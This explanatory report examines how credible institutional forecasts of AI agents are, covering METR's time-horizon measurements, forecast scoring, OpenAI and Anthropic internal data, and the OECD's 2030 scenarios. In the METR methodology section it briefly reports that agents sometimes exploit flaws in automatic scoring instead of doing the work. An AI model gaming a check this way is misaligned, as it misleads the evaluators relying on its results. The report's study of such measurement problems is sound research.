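# How credible are institutional forecasts of autonomous AI agents' capabilities and deployment?

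## What these forecasts claim and how they can be checked

Institutional forecasts of AI agents are published claims about what this new kind of software will be able to do and how much people will rely on it. Governments, international organisations, research firms and consultancies issue them, often for dates between 2027 and 2030, and ministers, company boards and journalists quote them. They range from a single percentage to long narratives about possible futures. Their credibility depends partly on whether they could be shown to be wrong.

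### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. If someone wants a refund for a broken kettle, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent searches the person's email for the receipt, reads the returns policy on the shop's website and fills in the form. Suppose the form rejects the order number because the kettle came from a separate seller trading on the shop's site. The agent then has to notice the failure, work out the cause, find the seller's address, write to it, and check the inbox two days later for a reply. Each step is easy, but the whole task is hard because it has many steps, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it, and because nobody could have written out the steps beforehand.

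Developers build an agent around a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools added to the model, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the code that connects them. The model proposes an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans again.

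People who count AI agents define them differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires planning, adaptation to uncertain outcomes, and "little to no human oversight". The AI developer Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counts any AI system with tools that let it act, however closely a person supervises it, and concedes that the field has no agreed definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates single agents from "agentic AI", a term that *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves for several co-ordinated agents working over long periods. The glossary in the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* is looser still. Its examples of agentic AI are autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, which usually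 means software that repeats a fixed routine of clicks and keystrokes. An old payroll script might therefore meet the British definition, though it would certainly not meet the Singapore one. Sellers also have reasons to stretch the term. The research firm Gartner, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of firms offering agentic AI were genuine.

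### What agents can do and what people let them do

A capability forecast is a claim about what the best agents will be able to do by a given date. A deployment forecast is a claim about how widely people will use agents, or how much they will let agents decide, by a given date. (Engineers often use "deployment" more narrowly, for the stage at which a finished system becomes available. A system can be available and hardly used.)

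A forecast of what agents will be able to do can be right even when a forecast of how they will be used is wrong. Suppose an agent can match suppliers' invoices to orders and delivery notes, catch duplicates and send the bank transfers, and that in trials it makes fewer mistakes than the accounts department. Every company that tries it might still let it only prepare the payments and require a named employee to release each one, because auditors want a signature, insurers will not cover losses without one, and nobody has settled who pays when the agent sends money to a fraudster.

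Deployment has both breadth, which is how widely an agent is used, and depth, which is how much latitude people give it. An OECD working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, as summarised by the trade publication PPC Land, divides depth into four levels. At the first level, the system only recommends. At the second, it acts once a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth it acts with no human involvement. The invoice agent waits for approval, so it would remain at the second level even if a thousand companies bought it.

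Some evidence suggests that AI agents get less independence in practice than they could handle. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that new users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work also nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if ability alone were driving it. Anthropic calls this gap between ability and independence a "deployment overhang", but it sells these agents and has an interest in concluding that they can handle more independence. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by capability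 alone. It is also consistent with a early 2025 survey by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in which 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human checking of its output and 2% reported none.

### Predictions, scenarios and targets

A prediction is a claim that something will happen by a certain date. Many of the predictions about agents come from research firms and consultancies, which sell analysis and advice to businesses. Gartner (2025) predicts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Managers can use such a figure to defend a budget, software sellers can use it to show investors a market, and newspapers repeat it. A prediction is wrong if the date passes and the event has not happened. If the forecaster attached a probability, a single outcome is not enough to judge it, because an event with a 30%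 chance should still happen fairly often. Judging the probabilities requires a run of such forecasts.

Foresight bodies mostly write scenarios. A foresight body is a unit, usually in a government or an international organisation, that studies possible futures to inform policy. A scenario describes one such future for planning purposes, usually without a probability. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties, and does not assess how likely each future is. It also leaves out anything the British government might do in response, so that departments can test a draft policy against each future. A scenario can be wrong because it contradicts itself or ignores evidence available when it was written, but not merely because it never happened. A whole set fails if events fall outside all of its scenarios.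 That last test is lenient here, since the Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five.

Governments and firms also set targets, which are levels they say they intend to reach and can act to bring about. China's "AI+" plan, in a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for the penetration rate of smart devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027. This target is as much an instruction to officials and companies as a statement about 2027. The government could miss it, but hitting it would be little evidence of foresight, because the people who set the target would have used money and authority to meet it. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that nobody has explained how officials will measure penetration, so the target may also be difficult to miss.

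Readers often encounter forecasts and scenarios side by side. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, contains both capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios developed with the OECD. A minister who remembers one vivid scenario as "what the experts expect" has mistaken it for a prediction.

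### Making a forecast checkable

Readers can check a forecast only if it includes a date, a quantity, a definition and a data source. These are its resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for judging whether the forecast came true.

Estimates of AI adoption can differ fourfold depending on the survey used. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, a survey of workers found that about 41% used generative AI in their jobs, and a survey of executives found that firms that had adopted AI employed about 78% of the workforce. All three figures can be correct. Most American firms are very small and the largest are the most likely to adopt AI, so the share of firms that use AI is much lower than the share of people who work for those firms. A forecast that "half of American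 business" would use AI by the end of 2025 could therefore be judged right by the executive survey and wrong by the other two. Britain shows the same gap. For mid-2026, the Office for National Statistics reports AI use by 35% of businesses with ten or more employees, but by 55% of employees.

The wording of survey questions matters nearly as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; then it began to ask about use in any business function. Reported use among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points between the old series and the new, more than doubling. A forecast of rapid adoption in manufacturing could have come true that month because the question changed.

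Take an invented sentence of the kind that turns up in conference brochures: "AI agents will soon transform British business." "Soon" is easy to repair, with a date such as the end of 2028. "Transform" is harder, and has to give way to something that a person can count, say the share of businesses using agents. Then somebody has to do the counting. The published breakdown of AI use from the Office for National Statistics has no line for agents. The survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology does have one: in early 2025, 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, which works out at about 1% of all businesses. A threshold of 10% would thus mean roughly a tenfold rise. The department's loose glossary comes with the data, unfortunately, and in follow-up interviews very few businesses could define how agentic AI worked. A forecaster who wants to use this source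 has to accept its definition and say so. The sentence then becomes:

> There is a 30% chance that the department's last business survey with fieldwork in 2027 or 2028 will show at least 10% of private businesses with five or more employees using agentic AI, as its 2025 glossary defines the term. If the department runs no such survey, or changes the definition, the forecast is void.

Anyone can score a forecast that a tenth of businesses will take up agents, but it loses part of what the brochure meant by "transform", because that many businesses could take up agents without much changing. Among British businesses with ten or more employees that already use AI, only 10% say they use it extensively. A forecaster can add a question about extent of use, but no list of countable questions will fully capture the meaning of "transform".

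Economists have checked some forecasts that meet these conditions. American firms tell the Census Bureau whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels compared the answers with what the firms reported six months later. On average, the expectations came within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. That error was sizeable relative to the growth in AI use, since the national rate rose from roughly 6% to roughly 10% in the year to September 2025, by Allen's figures. Although the firms were predicting their own behaviour only half a year ahead, adoption was slower than they expected at first and then, for a while, faster.

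### Scoring a forecaster

Before a forecast's date arrives, the best check on it is usually a base rate, meaning how often similar forecasts or events have come true in the past. Suppose that twenty earlier technologies had reached 1% of firms and that four of them later reached 10% within three years. A forecaster would start from a 20% chance that agents will do the same, and move away from it only for stated reasons. Most of the disagreement is then about which technologies are similar enough to compare. AI in general is an encouraging comparison, since its use among British businesses with ten or more employees rose from about 12% to 35% in under three years. Someone who thinks letting software make decisions is more like letting it drive a car might choose self-driving cars instead, and may start lower.

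Once enough dates have passed, one can ask about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. The Brier score puts a number on the size of the errors. For each event, write 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, square the difference, and average the squares over all the events:

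Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Say that two forecasters consider the same five events, of which three happen. Anna gives each event 90% and Ben gives each 60%.

| | Each event that happened (3) | Each event that did not (2) | Total | Brier score |
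|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.03 + 1.62 = 1.65 | 0.33 |
| Ben, 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.48 + 0.72 = 1.20 | 0.24 |

Anna leaned the right way more often than not but still scored worse than someone who said 50% each time. The score squares each error, so her confidence made her score 0.15 better than Ben's on each event that happened and 0.45 worse on each one that did not. Ben was perfectly calibrated, since he said 60% each time and three out of five events happened, but his forecasts did not distinguish those three from the other two. A forecaster who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the other two would have scored 0.01.

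Five events are also far too few to judge a forecaster by. If one more of them had happened, Anna would have scored 0.17 and Ben 0.20, so she would have looked better.

Institutional forecasts of agents are hard to score this way. Scenarios usually have no probabilities attached, and targets are statements of intent. Predictions tend to be stated without odds. Gartner's 15%, for example, is a share of decisions, not the probability that agents will reach that share. If a prediction like this is read as a certainty, it scores 0 if it comes true and 1 if it fails. If it is read as "a bit more likely than not", at 60%, it scores 0.16 or 0.36. Readers have to guess which was meant, and a firm whose prediction fails can say it meant the weaker one.

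## The measured trend in how long a task AI agents can complete

Forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do have an advantage over forecasts of how widely firms will use them, because capability forecasts can extend an existing series of measurements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of task that the best agents can complete, and has found that this length doubles every few months. The OECD's projections to 2030 draw on the trend, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart "a key reference" for the *International AI Safety Report*. A government that plans around either document therefore relies on a couple of hundred computing tasks, the people METR paid to attempt them, and a fitted curve.

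METR has less to gain from reporting a steep trend than the companies whose models it tests. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

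METR measures the length of a task by timing people on it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), which limits the effect of one very slow person. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates its length. Task lengths range from about a second to more than 20 hours.

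An agent then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR's staff review suspicious passes, since agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The last stage is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty. The formula, which METR writes slightly differently, is:

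p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β (beta) is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to each member of a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one problem do not count as twenty problems. Turned round, the formula gives the task length for any success rate:

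t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. It is often misread as the time the agent works, but agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

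### From a 50% chance to a 95% chance

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer matters as much as its 50% horizon. METR first put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

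At 80%, (1/p − 1) is 1/4. In minutes, then:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β)

Taking logarithms gives 1/β = ln(289/27) / ln 4 = 2.37 / 1.39 = 1.71, so β is about 0.58. With this slope, the same curve gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

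The success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. An eight-hour task, well beyond the horizon, still has a 43% chance of success. But a company that wants the right result 19 times out of 20 can delegate only tasks of up to two minutes.

The bottom rows extrapolate the fitted curve beyond what the data can support. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could swing the result. Agents also occasionally fail trivial tasks. A logistic curve leaves almost no room for such failures, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate them, which lowers the horizon at high success rates. METR found that other reasonable curves could raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation also flattened every curve slightly. Two minutes is therefore probably too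 low for Opus 4.5, but nobody has measured the correct figure, which a payroll department would need.

### The doubling time

METR's original paper reported that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months (196 days), though this estimate used the original measurements for the oldest models. The doubling time was 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

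The same chart yields a doubling time of seven months or 4.3 months, depending on the starting year, and the choice matters a great deal for projections to 2030. From January 2026 to the end of 2030, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 380, and a 4.3-month doubling time multiplies it by about 16,000.

Part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 came from the change of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its confidence interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so the old estimate lies just outside it.

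These are some of METR's readings, with the ranges it gets by redrawing tasks at random from its set and fitting the curve again:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
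| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The rows down to Opus 4.5 show the January figures, from before METR fixed its mistake. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The trend has continued since. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable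 share of spending on computing power. Progress had not slowed by November, but the forecast also allows for a slowdown in 2027.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on its own tasks and rates many of those tasks by how long a human expert would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. It also found that success on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Because the institute used different tasks, these results are useful support for the claim that growth is exponential, but they offer less support for the shorter doubling times. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though the length of task that models could complete differed greatly between fields.

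### When the tasks run out

METR can locate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time only if it has tasks that the agent usually fails. By early 2026 it had few such tasks left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, none would take longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed humans on just five of the 31, relying on estimates for the rest. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the edge of the data, so its estimated value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee (2026) discussed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, stretches from 5 hours to 66. METR now warns on its live page that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

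Better performance on short tasks can lower a model's measured 50% horizon. METR showed this by taking Opus 4.6's record and changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Those few failures had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so without them it dropped more steeply for long tasks.

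A handful of tasks can change the estimated horizon just as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a small group of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. METR accepts the scores as legitimate and attributes the drop to the small number of tasks.

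The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors tend to inflate the listed times of the longest tasks. A task listed at an extreme length, such as 20 hours, is more likely to be a shorter one that METR has overestimated than a longer one that it has underestimated. Correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

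Most of these corrections would lower the newest models' horizons at 50% success and raise them at 80%. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours rather than 12, the trend is one doubling behind, which would delay a long-range forecast by only about four months. Errors that grow as models improve matter more, because they change the slope of the trend as well as its level. Several of the errors METR suspects are of this kind, as they barely affect the older models.

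METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The exponential growth continued on tasks that software can check, but results were much poorer on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the failures did not surprise him.

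### Benchmark tasks and office tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end, and METR has never claimed that an eight-hour horizon means an agent can do a day of somebody's job. The people it times are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when a person judges the whole piece of work rather than relying on an automatic check.

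Until recently, outsiders could only guess how large the difference was. In September 2026, OpenAI released figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and it updated them in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged from the sessions whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. According to the November post, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

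The averages hide wide differences between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability. The successes were also not all autonomous, since in the September data a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

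In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing about a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Both statements can be true if "able to" means "sometimes does", which is why a target is easy to meet when it doesn't include a success rate.

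In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the company figures with METR's trend. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure in the agents' favor to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He finds that METR's trend implies task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

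Naam derived those larger numbers from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, and Naam used a rule of thumb that five points on it correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR's own 80% reading for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, so this comparison probably understates the gap. Some of the gap also comes from measuring different people's time. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, so a job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes could count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. Even with the full tenfold adjustment, Naam's benchmark figure would still be three or four times as long as the OpenAI one.

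Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. METR's formula allows a rough check if each of OpenAI's two groups of tasks is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes on the curve through the March figures and about 2 hours 15 minutes on the curve through the October figures. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

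Each of these curves passes through only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of those points, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. The pattern still makes sense, because OpenAI's agents became much more likely to complete a long task and only slightly more reliable on short ones. How fast agents appear to be improving at real work could therefore differ considerably depending on how often the work has to be right. METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar on its own tasks, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If the workplace pattern holds up, that expectation does not apply to office work.

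METR has also tried measuring open-ended work by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement; below it, the agent achieves more for the money. The first test used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and that the best model achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and this is only one contest, which people had already optimised heavily. But it is real work with a measurable result, and the agents stopped finding improvements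 fairly early.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

A forecaster who extends METR's line assumes that the pace will stay the same. The pace might change if agents speed up the research that produces better agents. METR tested this at Anthropic over 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, with about 15 staff interviews and access to internal data on unreleased models. It published the results on 5 November.

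METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every two. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. METR's is higher because it included the unreleased models, so a trend drawn from public models alone may lag behind what the companies have.

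The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller speedup. On its internal version of the index, progress since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year, according to iXBT, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024.

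METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Others dispute how much AI contributed. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little thought, and a faster engineer does not make a whole company proportionally faster. METR also concedes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The time horizon has the same weakness,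 so both measures could be wrong in the same way.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the result unsurprising and alarming, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR could respond only by disclosing that Anthropic had made cuts and whether a finding depended on them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive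 and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. It is hard to say how that affected its incentives, because investors like fast progress but the company's chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It said that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view.

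## The OECD's four AI trajectories to 2030

METR considers possible obstacles only 12 months ahead, so anyone who wants a figure for 2030 has to assume how long the trend will last. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures based on different assumptions, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper, published on 3 February 2026, uses evidence up to October 2025.

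### How the authors built the scenarios

The authors, from the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit and its AI division, reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and used standard foresight techniques such as horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios. Of the nine interviewees, all named in the paper, eight work at universities, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell in Berkeley, and one works at the British AI Security Institute. None works for an AI company, so the group excludes people with a product to sell but also most of the people who see new models before their release.

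The OECD paper also extends METR's trend to 2030, using a different rule for each scenario. It describes these projections as one supplementary input among many.

To compare the four futures, they used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 means roughly human performance. These are the scores for the most capable systems:

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
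|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

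The paper describes its 2030 scores as hypothetical, and they are not derived from a calculation. The OECD finalised the baseline ratings in November 2024, still calls the indicators a beta version, and has acknowledged that the ratings needed updating for the systems of 2025. The paper nevertheless labels the differences between the baseline and 2030 scores "change from 2025", so some of the progress it assigns to the five years to 2030 may already have happened.

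Metacognition covers how well a system checks its own reasoning and identifies what it does not know. It matters most for agents because an agent that cannot detect its own mistakes needs a person to monitor it.

### What agents do in each scenario

If progress stalls, the agents of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. When a company wants to move its payroll to new software, a job of several weeks, an employee has to split the work into short, clearly defined pieces, supply the background for each one and check the results, because the agent loses track of what it is doing on long tasks.

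If progress slows, an agent can do larger pieces of work, which would take a person hours or days, and its reliability is often competitive with a person's. The employee still defines each piece, gives detailed guidance and reviews the important decisions.

If progress continues, the employee states the aim and the limits, and the agent does most of the rest, including writing to the software supplier and the personnel department. The authors expect such agents to handle many fully digital professional tasks that take a person about a month.

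If progress accelerates, the agent itself might decide that the company needs new payroll software. It pursues broad strategic goals, revises them when circumstances change and consults people where necessary. The length and complexity of a task no longer limit it.

These descriptions mix capability with deployment because, as the interviewees pointed out, people partly choose how closely to supervise an agent. A company could have an agent as capable as the one in the third scenario but supervise it like the one in the second.

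### Where "24 days" comes from

For each scenario, the paper also gives the length of software task that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030. If progress continues, the length is 24 days. The annex on trend extrapolation gives enough information to reproduce this figure.

The starting point is 137 minutes, which was METR's reading for GPT-5, and the doubling time is seven months. (Elsewhere, the annex gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes. Somebody may have misread 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes.) The annex gives no starting date, but there are about 56 months between October 2025, when the evidence ends, and mid-2030. That is enough time for eight doublings:

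137 minutes × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes ≈ 585 hours

The 585 hours are human working time, so they equal about 73 eight-hour days. Dividing by 24 gives 24 days, which assumes that people work 24 hours a day.

The authors treat months the same way. They stop extrapolating at one month, which they set at 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), counts a month as 167 working hours, so the OECD's month is more than four times as long.

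The printed figure of "24 days" stands for three and a half months of one person's work, but readers will probably take it to mean about five working weeks and so underestimate the scenario. However, this is the task length at 50% success. The paper estimates that the length at 80% success is five to ten times shorter, or about one and a half to three working weeks. Because the paper describes the scenario as one with high reliability, its month-long tasks may be somewhat optimistic.

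In two of the other scenarios, the doubling time itself changes. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take:

d × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1) months

When progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so r is 1.3. If d is 7 months and the total is 56 months, 1.3ⁿ is 3.4 and n is about 4.7. The 137 minutes then grow to 58 hours, which the paper gives as 2 days, again counting 24 hours to a day and rounding down.

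When progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so r is 0.9. This makes n about 15.3, and the task length passes 90,000 hours, or about 45 years of one person's work. The paper gives only "more than one month". The formula stops making sense soon afterwards, because infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, so the task length would be infinite by August 2031.

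The stalled scenario assumes one more doubling and then a plateau. That gives 274 minutes, or just over four and a half hours, but the paper lists 4 hours.

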